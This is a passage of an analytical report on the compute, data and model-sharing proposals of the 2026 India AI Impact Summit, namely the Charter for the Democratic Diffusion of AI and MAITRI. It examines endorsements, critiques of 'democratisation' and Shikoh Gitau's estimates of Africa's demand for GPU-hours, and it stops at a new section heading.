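# Shared Compute, Data and Models at the 2026 India AI Impact Summit

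## What poorer countries lack and what the summit proposed to share

The India AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in a developing country. The text of the summit's declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists ninety countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsers.

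Part of the summit dealt with what the Indian government calls foundational AI resources: computing power, datasets, AI models and skilled people. A few rich countries, and a few companies within them, dominate the supply. India wanted to make these resources affordable and shareable for countries that have little of them. Its two main proposals were the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is a voluntary text on access, and MAITRI, a platform through which countries would share what they have.

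### Compute, datasets and weights

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very long series of arithmetic operations. Numbers called weights determine what those operations do, and a large model has billions of them. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training software then feeds in examples from a dataset, compares the model's output with the right answer (for a language model, the next word in the text) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights capture many of the patterns in the data. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can then run the model without repeating the training.

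A model's training data limits what it can do, so a model trained on little Swahili will write poor Swahili. Compute limits how large the model can be and how much data it can be trained on. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* defines compute as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale. Most AI processing happens on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which are usually rented or rationed by the GPU-hour, meaning one GPU in use for one hour.

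Training and running AI models is expensive. Since about 2010, the compute used to train them has doubled roughly every six months. According to an estimate in the World Bank's report, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, and a single advanced Nvidia chip costs $30,000 to $40,000. The expense continues after training because every answer a model gives takes more computation.

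### Where the resources are

After the summit, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb, two officials at the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, cited two statistics to argue for wider access, The Statesman reported in *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology*. They wrote that high-income countries host 86% of the world's top high-performance computers and that low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data-centre capacity. Both figures match the World Bank's report, but they measure something narrower than they appear to.

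The World Bank got the 86% figure by counting machines on the June 2025 edition of TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the 500 supercomputers that solve a standard set of equations fastest. It got the 0.1% figure by adding up the megawatts of co-location data centres, whose owners rent space and power to many customers. That total excludes the centres that cloud companies build for their own use. The Bank called its findings "just indicative", because companies guard such information and countries have no common standard for reporting it.

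| Measure (World Bank) | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of TOP500 supercomputers, June 2025 | 86% | 14% | none |
| Combined speed of those supercomputers | 97% | 3% | none |
| Power capacity of co-location data centres, June 2025 | 77% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| Purchases of US cloud computing, 2023 | 84% | 16% | about 0% |

Low-income countries have 9% of the world's population and barely register on any of these measures. That finding is solid, but the supercomputer shares are out of date. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the ranking in first place, with a speed of 2.198 exaflop/s (billions of billions of calculations per second) out of 18.74 for the whole list, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). That one machine, in a country that the World Bank counted as middle-income, supplies about 12% of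 the total, so the 97% figure can no longer be right. The top ten did not change in the November edition, TOP500 (2026) announced.

LineShine is weak evidence about AI, though. It appears to run on ordinary processors without the low-precision accelerators that AI work relies on, and TOP500 noted in *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* that it ranked only fourth on a mixed-precision test. The power capacity of AI-oriented data centres is a better guide. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts it at 13.8 gigawatts worldwide in 2024. The United States had 67% of that, and the ten largest national markets together had 93%, leaving 7% for all other countries.

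Most countries have no AI data centre. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reported that 32 countries had one, and cited a survey that found one Harvard institute had more computing power than all African-owned AI facilities combined. Africa has more than 140 general-purpose co-location and large cloud data centres, but most are in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). Blackouts occur daily in much of West and Central Africa.

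A country without chips can rent them abroad, and the World Bank considers compute highly tradable. But relying on distant data centres can slow work down. Qhala, a Kenyan startup building a language model for African languages, rents from data centres outside the continent. Its employees cram their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster, the NZ Herald reported.

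Cheap electricity may not be enough to attract data centres to the poorer countries that have it. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, tested this with a model of trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price, so the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% from country to country. Modest difficulties with regulation, financing or trust are enough to cancel the gain from cheap power.

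The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that debt leaves many governments with little money for AI industrial policy, and that their realistic opportunity is to help businesses adopt the technology. This is a serious objection to any plan that starts with chips. But shortages also limit adoption. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 93% in high-income ones, and that fewer than 5% have basic digital skills, against 66%. Most training data is still in English. Visits to ChatGPT per internet user were 50 times higher in high-income than in low-income countries in May 2025, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, though part of that gap reflects the use of rival products.

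### What people can copy and what runs out

A pool of 1,000 GPUs yields 24,000 GPU-hours a day. Only one team can use each hour, and unused hours can't be saved for later. Whoever shares compute has to decide who gets it and who pays, and has to find new funding each year. South Korea has given startups vouchers worth up to $33,000 for local cloud services, and several Chinese cities have promised theirs between $140,000 and $280,000. The World Bank has reservations about such schemes because they are expensive to sustain, risk favouring startups and universities that are already well placed, and do nothing about the underlying scarcity of chips.

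Datasets and model weights are files, so an owner can share a copy at almost no cost and still have the original. But once the owner has shared copies, nobody can recall them. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, give the example of LLaMA, a language model whose weights Meta meant to release only to academics and others it approved case by case. Within about a week someone had leaked the weights, and anyone could download them. Privacy law or copyright may restrict permission to share a dataset, but sharing it does not reduce the supply.

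Free model weights, however, are least useful to the countries with the least compute. A health ministry that downloads a large model for free still needs GPU-hours to run it, and more if it wants to adapt the model to a local language.

Countries can share know-how through teaching without losing it, but an engineer can only be in one place, usually where the chips are. TechRepublic reported that Nicolás Wolovick runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing centres, and that the best students there routinely leave for the United States or Europe.

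In an issue note attached to its *Administrative Circular* of November 2025, the Government of India suggested that foundational AI resources could evolve into "shared global Public Goods". It had in mind the precedent of digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems, such as India's for identity and payments, on which others build services. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can be shut out. Published weights and open datasets come close to meeting that definition. GPU-hours do not, because each hour one person uses is unavailable to others and providers can refuse access. Calling them a public good also does not settle who would pay for them.

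### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

The word "democratising" needs the same care. Seger and colleagues wrote their paper because AI companies were promising to democratise the technology and meant different things by it. They distinguish four:

- **Use.** More people can use AI tools, because the tools are cheaper, simpler or more widely available.
- **Development.** More people take part in designing and building AI, with the help of shared models, grants of compute, training, or software that requires no programming.
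- **Profits.** The money that AI earns reaches more people. Taxes are one route. Another is a "windfall clause", by which a firm binds itself in advance to donate part of its profits if they ever exceed some large fraction of world output, such as 1%.
- **Governance.** The people whom AI affects have a say in decisions about it, for example through legislation or through assemblies of randomly chosen citizens.

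These aims can conflict. A drug-discovery model is very useful to a fairly small group of researchers, but a malicious user could use it to find new poisons. If the public, after a fair process, wanted access to such a model restricted, restricting it would make the governance of AI more democratic but its use and development less so. Seger and colleagues hold that governance should take precedence in such cases, because wide access has value only if it serves the interests of the people it affects. They would prefer that people say "broad accessibility" when they simply mean "available to everyone".

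By that test, most of what India put forward in New Delhi concerns accessibility. The issue note covers wider use and development of AI. It mentions economic participation but has no scheme for distributing profits, and it doesn't specify who should decide when access ought to stop. *AI summit democratisation must mean power not just access*, a Deccan Herald opinion article published before the summit, makes this complaint in its title. The Indian government could fairly reply that the summit process gave more states a voice than earlier summits had.

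### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The earlier summits began with concern about the dangers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU discussed those dangers at Bletchley Park, and several governments later set up AI safety institutes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, the agenda expanded to include sustainability, public-interest AI and access to infrastructure, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's, where the corresponding heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the Delhi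 text. A word count is a crude measure, and one of the Delhi working groups did deal with safe and trusted AI, but the main business had clearly become spreading the technology to places that lack it.

Other bodies had already proposed to pay for that spread. Current AI, an organisation for AI in the public interest, emerged from the Paris summit. Its founder, Martin Tisné, who had been France's public-interest envoy for that summit, spoke in New Delhi at a session on funding access to compute, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways of financing AI capacity-building. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* sets out the request, which referred to an advisory body's recommendation of a Global Fund on AI. The resulting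 report, dated July 2025, looked for ways to bring every country to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres put a figure of $3 billion on the fund, and in July he was still making the case for it, GDN Online reported. Because member states had asked only for voluntary options, the money depends on what donors choose to give.

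### The working group and its three questions

Seven working groups, which the organisers called chakras, prepared the Delhi summit. Saurabh Garg, the senior civil servant at India's statistics ministry, chaired the one on democratising AI resources, with co-chairs from Egypt and Kenya. Garg previously headed the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. More than 30 countries took part, along with international organisations.

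In *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026), an interview after the summit, Garg said the group had deliberately avoided starting from the positions of the leading AI countries. Its members were mainly concerned about the concentration of compute, good datasets and advanced models, and some regions also worried about talent. These concerns came from a fear that much of the Global South would neither take a full part in AI-driven development nor benefit from it.

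The group held its first meeting online on 6 November 2025. It lasted ninety minutes, and delegates had a further week to send written comments on the issue note. The note itself is short and contains no figures. In it the Government of India argued that wider access would let countries build applications for their own needs in health, farming and education, and would make AI systems more representative of the world's people. It also claimed, in passing, that spreading resources out would reduce systemic risks. The note ends with three questions for the participants:

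1. How can international cooperation give countries, particularly in the Global South, better and more affordable access to foundational AI resources?
2. What practical routes exist for pooling and sharing AI infrastructure, so that AI ecosystems develop more equitably?
3. What can development institutions, technology providers and advanced economies do to make foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and infrastructure accessible and affordable?

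Compute is the hardest resource to pool, because a country that lends a GPU-hour cannot use that hour itself. The note raises the question of what rich countries and technology companies could contribute, but does not address why they would want to.

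## The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI came out of the working group on democratising AI resources. The Indian government published it as a separate document. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of what the summit produced, has separate entries for the Charter and the summit declaration. Many accounts confuse the two, although the declaration has 92 endorsers and the Charter has 25.

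### Aims and omissions

The declaration gives the most authoritative description of the Charter, because governments negotiated the wording. In its passage on AI resources, the endorsers agree that digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity must be in place before AI can be of much use. They recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to obtain, so that every country can "develop, adopt and deploy" AI for its citizens. They then take note of the Charter, which they call a "voluntary and non-binding framework". Its purposes are to widen access to these resources, encourage innovation that suits local needs and make countries' AI ecosystems more resilient.

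Other official descriptions add little. The Indian government's March 2026 press release, National e-Governance Division's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), described the Charter as a way to promote wider access to computing resources, datasets and AI models, but left out skilled people, the fourth foundational resource. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and ICSI, the professional body for India's company secretaries, both specified that the access should be affordable, in such similar wording that they probably drew on one official summary. The following account of the Charter's content is based on these summaries, not on its own clauses.

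The official summaries set out aims but assign no tasks to governments, technology companies, development banks or anyone else. They don't specify who would supply and pay for the GPU-hours, or how a startup in Nairobi could apply for them. "Access to models" could mean weights that a health ministry runs on its own machines, or a paid account that an American company can close. Someone also has to decide how to license the datasets and protect the privacy of the people whose records or voices they contain.

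The summaries also do not mention a fund, a deadline, a secretariat or a duty to report progress. The Charter may still include some of these, since a summary can leave things out. But a host government would normally advertise a fund or a secretariat, and India advertised other summit results in some detail.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are a useful comparison to the Charter. Thirteen companies signed them, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to Singh and colleagues' assessment of the summit for the think tank Carnegie India. The companies promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems, and to test those systems better in under-represented languages and cultures. These promises are also voluntary, but it is clear which company made each one and which product it covers. The companies are to report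 through the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing voluntary scheme, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Neither promise requires a company to share compute, data or models.

The lack of funding is a serious gap because data centres are expensive. South Centre cites industry estimates that put the lower end of construction costs in the Asia-Pacific region at $5–6 million per megawatt. Building in Africa can cost 10–20% more than the global average, and tropical heat often raises maintenance budgets 15–25% above those of temperate regions. The brief suggests that the UN's proposed Global Fund on AI could help with these costs. If donors supplied the full $3 billion Secretary-General Guterres requested, and all of it went into construction at the Asia-Pacific price,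 it would pay for 500–600 megawatts. That is around 4% of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2024, and the fund is also meant to cover skills and data. The fund and the Charter are independent proposals.

The declaration further limits the Charter by saying that its purposes apply "while respecting national laws". Privacy and copyright law therefore still govern which datasets a country may share, and export controls still govern which chips and software may leave it. A government could endorse the Charter and refuse an export licence without contradicting itself.

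### Who endorsed what

Singh and colleagues report that 25 "countries and international organizations" supported the Charter, so the number of countries may be lower than 25. They do not name the endorsers. India's published list is for the declaration, so the presence of the United States, China, Russia and Britain on it is not evidence that any of them endorsed the Charter. It is unclear which AI powers stayed out of the Charter.

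At least 67 of the declaration's 92 endorsers are not among the Charter's 25. More than 30 countries took part in the working group that produced the Charter, so at least several of them had not endorsed it by the end of April 2026, when Singh and colleagues published. They may have done so since.

In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the declaration's endorsers "take note of" the Charter but do not adopt it. In United Nations usage, that phrase signals neither approval nor disapproval, as the General Assembly restated in 2001. Diplomats choose it when they have to mention a document that some of them don't want to support. The Delhi summit was not a UN meeting, but the people who negotiate these texts know the convention. Elsewhere in the declaration, the endorsers use a warmer verb when they "recognize" that a set of voluntary principles on efficient AI "would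 guide us".

The endorsers used the same reserved wording for the Charter as for the Global AI Impact Commons (a collection of AI use cases) and a network of scientific institutions.

The summit's final declaration records that the Charter exists but does not adopt or endorse it. Two well-placed accounts get this wrong. Carnegie India's notes to the interview by Singh and Garg call the Charter a collective commitment "adopted in the summit's final declaration", and *India & the Olympics of AI*, McKey's commentary for Harvard's Ash Center, describes it as endorsed by the declaration's signatories. Those signatories include the United States and China, whose joint backing for an Indian text on sharing AI resources would have been remarkable.

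Counts of the declaration's endorsers also vary by source, mostly because more joined over time. The Week reported 88 on 21 February. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) had 89 by early March, and McKey gives 91. The ministry's list now has 92 entries, but two are organisations, so South Centre's figure of 92 countries is two too high.

Although the text is about countries with little compute, its list of endorsers is less tilted towards the Global South than the summit's publicity would suggest. It includes all 27 EU members but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the four countries that host most of Africa's data centres, are missing. Slow paperwork may explain some of the absences, and nothing indicates that either government objected to the passage on AI resources.

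### Access and control

Critics objected to the summit's idea of democratisation before anyone had seen the Charter. In January 2026, four researchers connected with the AI Now Institute, an American organisation critical of the technology industry, and the Aapti Institute in India published an essay on the agenda, *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026). They thought the democratisation track could begin by challenging the concentration of compute and data in a few large companies, but feared it would settle for the more comfortable aim of "more compute, and everyone gets an LLM" (a large language model).

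Deshmukh and colleagues argued that the number of people who use AI, and even the number of firms that sell it, can rise quickly while control and much of the profit stay where they were. A startup in a developing country may build a useful farming or teaching application, but it usually builds on somebody else's model, which runs on somebody else's chips. The model's owner can raise the price, change the terms or launch a rival product. They pointed to the deals that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had been making in India, which in their view made the country a place to adapt existing models and find customers for them, but gave it little control over the models themselves.

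They also had evidence from India's own record. The Indian government presents UPI, its open payment system, as a model for sharing AI. UPI is a public protocol on which any approved firm can build a payment app, and Indians use it on a vast scale. Yet two American-owned apps dominate it, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe. Access still had value, since a shopkeeper who can take digital payments is better off whoever made the app. But UPI shows that a concentrated market can form on top of an open system, and the Charter's known aims include nothing that would prevent the same outcome in AI.

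Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, takes the objection a step further in an interview published by AI Now Institute. Tang argues that if a country gets its own servers and chips, but the model and the rules for running it still come from Silicon Valley or Beijing, the country has "just distributed the terminals" of a centralised authority. Tang thinks this might even be worse than having no local compute, because the servers would give that authority a source of real-time data. That depends on the set-up, since a ministry that runs downloaded weights on a machine it controls need not send data to anyone. It is harder to dismiss Tang's broader point that a country can own hardware and still have no say over the values and priorities that developers have trained into the model.

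In the Deccan Herald commentary published shortly before the summit opened, Astha Kapoor and Tim Davies were concerned with a different kind of power, involving the people on whom governments and companies use AI. They argued that defining democratisation as more users and more applications treats people as consumers, when a democracy should treat them as citizens who can contest a decision. They wanted something for AI similar to the social audits of India's rural work guarantee, in which villagers can examine official records in public and challenge what they find. They also wanted a role for frontline workers and repeated evaluation by communities in their own languages.

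Kapoor also co-wrote the AI Now essay, so the two pieces are not independent. Both predate the Charter, so neither is a response to it. McKey's later commentary makes a similar objection based on the declaration's wording. The passage on AI resources deals with access for countries, an ambition McKey observes is broad enough for the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Cuba and Iran all to endorse. Giving every state the means to deploy AI does not settle how citizens can constrain their state's use of it, and authoritarian governments can also spread a technology quickly.

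A policy could address one of these complaints without addressing the other. A government that obtains cheap GPU-hours becomes less dependent on foreign cloud companies, which partly answers Deshmukh and colleagues. But if it uses those hours to decide who gets welfare payments and gives claimants no way to appeal, Kapoor and Davies have even more reason to object.

India's reply to the first complaint is somewhat persuasive. In an article reported by The Statesman, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb of the IndiaAI Mission defined the goal as turning developing countries from "AI takers" into "AI makers", which means producing AI as well as receiving chatbots. The second complaint has had no comparable answer. The official descriptions of the Charter mention neither public participation nor any limit on how governments use what they receive. The summit's programme did little to address the complaint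 either. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* cites an Indian digital-rights group's mapping of the agenda, which suggested that the organisers had left little room for sessions on accountability or the redistribution of power.

### The trickle-down comparison

Vilas Dhar criticised the word "diffusion" during the summit's session on funding access to compute. According to Digital Watch, Dhar likened AI diffusion to trickle-down economics and argued that real democratisation requires institutions to intervene actively.

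Critics use the term "trickle-down economics" for the belief that if the rich are left to prosper, the gains will eventually reach everyone else. In the AI version, a few companies develop the technology where capital and chips are plentiful, and the rest of the world receives it later, in whatever form and at whatever price suits the sellers. The main role of policy is to remove obstacles to its spread.

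This is an unfair description of what the Indian government wants. A programme of public compute and datasets is an intervention, and Bhatia and Deb called for that. The optimistic view of diffusion also has decent economic support. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school, welcomed the Charter's emphasis on diffusion because the long-term economic advantage of a general-purpose technology comes from its spread through an economy. Cutting-edge research has benefits too, but a country can gain from the widespread use of a technology, such as the electric motor, without having invented it.

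Dhar's comparison is a stronger criticism of the Charter as an international instrument than as a domestic one. The Indian government can tax and spend to provide access within India, but under the Charter's known provisions, no one is responsible for funding access across borders. Without that funding, the spread of AI to poorer countries depends on the commercial interest of those who already have it and on occasional generosity, which is fairly close to what Dhar was describing.

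### Did agreement require a weak text?

The usual defence of a text like this is that nobody would have signed a stronger one. The United States refused to endorse the non-binding Paris statement in 2025 but endorsed the Delhi declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reads the American endorsement as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation, while the administration rejects binding international rules and new governance bodies. On that reading, the United States and perhaps several other countries would not have endorsed a binding declaration. The Takshashila Institution considered it a great sign that the United States, China, the EU, India, Britain and Russia had all signed the same document.

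This is a good defence of the declaration but a weaker one of the Charter. The Charter was a separate document that each government could choose whether to endorse, and about three-quarters of the declaration's endorsers did not. Any concessions on substance therefore did not win it broad support. The 25 willing participants might have agreed to something firmer, such as a fixed share of national compute for foreign researchers or a common licence for public datasets. Even they might have balked, or India might have preferred an easy text that others could join later. But the need to keep the great powers on board can explain the Charter's softness only if they joined it.

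Deshmukh and colleagues go further and consider voluntary arrangements themselves a risk, because they can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. They were criticising the whole summit series. The risk with the Charter is probably milder, in that officials may cite it as an achievement and put off the argument about who pays.

Governments accept binding rules on digital matters when powerful parties want them. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means* contrasts the declaration, which has no concrete commitments on open-source AI or other shared digital resources, with recent trade agreements between the United States and India, the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur, and the United States and Indonesia. Those agreements require the parties to change their laws so that commercial digital services and data can move freely across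 borders. India was therefore negotiating binding terms for digital commerce around the same time as it offered a voluntary text on sharing. Companies that export digital services have the support of strong governments, while countries short of compute have much less to bargain with.

### After Delhi

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, asked in March 2026 whether the Delhi texts would shape the UN's new arrangements for governing AI or be merely ceremonial. The main test was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum due to hold its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

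The preparations were favourable to the Charter's subject. According to South Centre, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, raised its lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills at the first consultation in January. The co-chairs held another consultation in New Delhi alongside the summit, then proposed themes that included "bridging AI divides", which covered capacity-building, access and digital foundations. This theme overlaps heavily with the Charter, but developing countries had been pressing these points in the UN before the Charter existed, so the overlap is not evidence of the Charter's influence. The Delhi declaration's list of endorsers includes Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, but not El Salvador, the other.

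South Centre's brief urged the Dialogue to build on the declaration's priorities. It also asked for infrastructure finance, technology transfer, and concrete commitments in place of general language about closing divides. The official accounts of the Charter lack all three.

The Dialogue was unlikely to adopt the Charter formally, because its task is to discuss and share practice, and the session was to end in a non-binding summary written by the co-chairs. South Centre, DFRLab and Carnegie India published their assessments before July, so these cannot be used to establish whether the Charter was included in that summary or in the September 2026 declaration of the BRICS group of emerging economies. BRICS would be a natural forum for the Charter, since all of its eleven members except South Africa endorsed the Delhi declaration. But a BRICS statement in favour of wider access to AI would count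 as support for the Charter only if it named the Charter or adopted its terms.

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in the first half of 2027. Singh and colleagues expect the emphasis on development to be "difficult to walk back" there, and think the harder job is to put the Delhi frameworks into operation. South Centre wants the Swiss hosts to review what earlier summits produced and whether anyone carried it out. Such a review of the Charter would have to begin by listing the endorsers and what each has since shared. The UN has scheduled a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact for later in 2027, during the General Assembly's 82nd session.

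## MAITRI and the pooling of compute across countries

The working group's other main result was MAITRI, a proposal about which shared machines, datasets and models a country could use and how its researchers would reach them. Saurabh Garg presented it on 20 February 2026, at the summit's session on funding access to compute. The name stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure and means "friendship" in Hindi. MAITRI has even less diplomatic standing than the Charter, because the summit declaration, in the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, does not mention it.

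### Six pillars

In the session transcript on Digital Watch, Garg lists six pillars that came out of the working group's discussions:

- Compute: GPUs and high-performance clusters should be affordable, reliable and less concentrated in a few places.
- Capability: countries should close the skills gap through joint research, shared standards and mutual learning.
- Collaboration: governments, foundations and private companies should provide resources together.
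- Connectivity: innovators need links to compute, and citizens need links to AI services they can trust.
- Compliance: rules should be firm enough to build trust and flexible enough for different societies.
- Context: open-source, modular software should let countries adapt AI to local needs without depending on one supplier.

Garg went through the pillars quickly, and the boundaries between some of them are unclear, but the design is clearer. MAITRI would be voluntary, non-binding and modular, so a country could take the parts that suit it. For example, one government might publish images of crop diseases and offer no compute, while another might only want GPU time for its universities. The users would mainly be innovators and researchers. Countries would contribute datasets as far as their own laws allowed, and the models would be open-source. Telangana Today's *India aims to ensure affordable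 AI computing access for all* (2026) reported that India was working on a way for government, philanthropists and companies to collaborate on compute. Garg named no supplier that had agreed to take part.

An Indian white paper, quoted in w.media's *India lays the roadmap for democratizing access to AI*, takes a similar approach. It recommends "a set of modular public-good enablers" instead of a single platform, on the grounds that they would give users predictable, transparent ways to use infrastructure they do not own.

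Garg wants MAITRI to be a digital public good that countries can adopt, customise and build on. Countries can copy the code of a booking portal, but not the GPUs behind it. Garg also expected some gain from better use of existing machines and from lower transaction costs, such as those of finding a provider and agreeing terms. For a country with almost no machines, the gain depends on other countries giving it access to theirs.

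When the moderator asked whether India would ration compute, Garg said the focus was on "intelligent prioritization" but did not say who would set the priorities for MAITRI.

### The working report

At the same session, Garg released a working version of *Opening Up Computational Resources for New AI Futures*, which was open for comments until 31 March 2026. Sushant Kumar of Kalpa Impact, an organisation that works between governments and technologists, said the research had informed the working group.

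The official notice, NeGD's *AI Resources Must Be Directed Towards Clearly Defined Public-Interest Outcomes* (2026), announces the report's launch but gives none of its findings. The fullest account, Devdiscourse's *India AI Summit Launches Report to Democratise Compute for Global South* (2026), gives the panel's conclusions instead. The speakers wanted shared regional facilities, compatible rules, cooperation among developing countries, and "catalytic" money, meaning public or charitable funds that take early risks so that commercial investors will follow. They also agreed that the debate should move from building data centres to using them for health, education, farming and climate work. These conclusions are sensible but include no quantities or prices, although one panellist had brought some.

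### African demand in GPU-hours

Shikoh Gitau, chief executive of the Kenyan AI startup Qhala, told the session that people ask for compute without knowing how much they need. A senior Kenyan official who visited Gitau's research laboratory in Nairobi had never seen a GPU before.

According to Gitau, Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research, and now has about 5% of that, or 125,000. Digital Watch's summary describes demand as "scaling to 7.5 million", but in the transcript Gitau gives 7.5 million as the total for three years. When Gitau used the estimate in negotiations with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Italy, they said they could donate 1.5 million hours.

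About 285 GPUs running continuously for a year would supply all 2.5 million GPU-hours. India's subsidised national pool has more than 38,000 GPUs.

| | GPU-hours | Equivalent in chips running all year |
|---|---|---|
| Available in Africa each year, according to Gitau | 125,000 | 14 |
| Italian donation | 1.5 million | 171 |
| African demand each year, according to Gitau | 2.5 million | 285 |
| India's pool at full use for a year | 333 million | 38,000 |

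Africa's estimated demand is therefore about 0.75% of what India's pool could supply. The Press Information Bureau (2026), the Indian government's publicity office, gives the pool's price as ₹65 an hour. At that rate, 2.5 million hours would cost a little under $2 million. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that India's communications minister put the cost of the pool's GPUs at about a third of the global average, so the same hours might cost $5–6 million elsewhere. Either amount is tiny compared with the $3 billion that António Guterres wants for a global fund. Gitau asked how many of the hours India could give, but Garg, who spoke last on the panel, did not give a number.

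Gitau's method uses a compute demand index, which ranks countries by how much compute they could use, and an AI Investment Readiness Index, which assesses whether they could run a computing facility. Gitau mentioned internet users, population, e-commerce and financial services as reasons for high demand, and power, talent and governance as parts of readiness. Gitau did not explain in the talk how the rankings translate into GPU-hours.

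The 5% is the least reliable of the figures. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) examined how 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network, got their compute. One percent had GPUs in their offices and another 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud. The rest used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits. The 5% is therefore a share of people, but Gitau applies it to hours. *Africa's AI moment* (Tsado and Miller) cites the 5% beside an estimate of 7 million GPU-hours of unmet training demand over three years. Gitau's numbers are probably related to these, since 95% of 7.5 million is 7.1 million.

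Tsado and Lee's data suggest that 125,000 available hours is too low. Most of the people who paid for cloud GPUs could afford about two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. The 4% comes to 440 people. If only half of them used their two hours a day, they would consume 160,000 GPU-hours a year.

Africa also has far more than 285 chips. Meka reports in *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era* that speakers at a G20 event celebrated a rise from 80 to 2,000 GPUs on the continent. Running all year, 2,000 GPUs would supply 17.5 million GPU-hours, seven times Gitau's estimate of demand. Africa therefore more likely lacks affordable access than hardware, at least for training and research. Nobody has a firm count, though. Manouan (2026) built an interactive map of Africa's AI-ready computing systems and describes it as the first open-source effort to compile such data.

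### What the estimate leaves out

Gitau's figure excludes the compute needed to run finished models for the public. A hospital group might train a model to read X-rays once, then use it on thousands of images a day for years. If African governments and companies adopt AI widely, running models could take far more compute than training them. World Economic Forum analysis cites a McKinsey estimate that Africa's demand for data-centre capacity of all kinds could rise from 0.4 gigawatts to 1.5–2.2 gigawatts by 2030, which would require $10–20 billion of construction. Africa Solutions Media Hub's *G7 endorsed AI Hub for Sustainable Development launches in Rome* (2025) reports an estimated gap of $30 billion in African compute investment. These sums are thousands of times the price of 2.5 million GPU-hours because they cover buildings, power and hardware for a whole economy.

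The estimate would also allow little training of large models from scratch. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024, around twelve times Gitau's annual figure of 2.5 million for the continent. The smaller amount would be enough for many small models and adaptations of existing ones. Building those may be the right aim, but it would not make Africa independent of foreign developers.

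People who have never had access to GPUs may not plan projects that need them. Tsado and Miller call this latent demand, and it would make any estimate based on current projects too low. GPU-hours are also an imprecise measure, because a new chip can do several times the work of an A100 in the same hour.

In the same talk, Gitau also gave figures in megawatts that are hard to reconcile with the first estimate. Gitau said Kenya does not need a gigawatt of compute and might manage with 200 megawatts, and that Burundi might need 50. An AI chip uses roughly one to two kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so the 285 chips estimated for all of Africa would need about half a megawatt at most. Fifty megawatts would run at least 25,000 chips, so the suggestion for Burundi alone is around a hundred times the estimate for the whole continent. Gitau may have been speaking loosely, or thinking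 of facilities for every kind of use, but a government that confused the two scales could make a very expensive mistake.

Vilas Dhar asked the panel what a development leader would have done ten years ago with an extra gigawatt of electricity, and could not imagine the answer being computation of uncertain short-term value. His question applies to larger projects, such as a 50-megawatt facility, which could compete with lighting homes in a country with little electricity. Half a megawatt for training and research would hardly do so.

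### The Nigerian paradox

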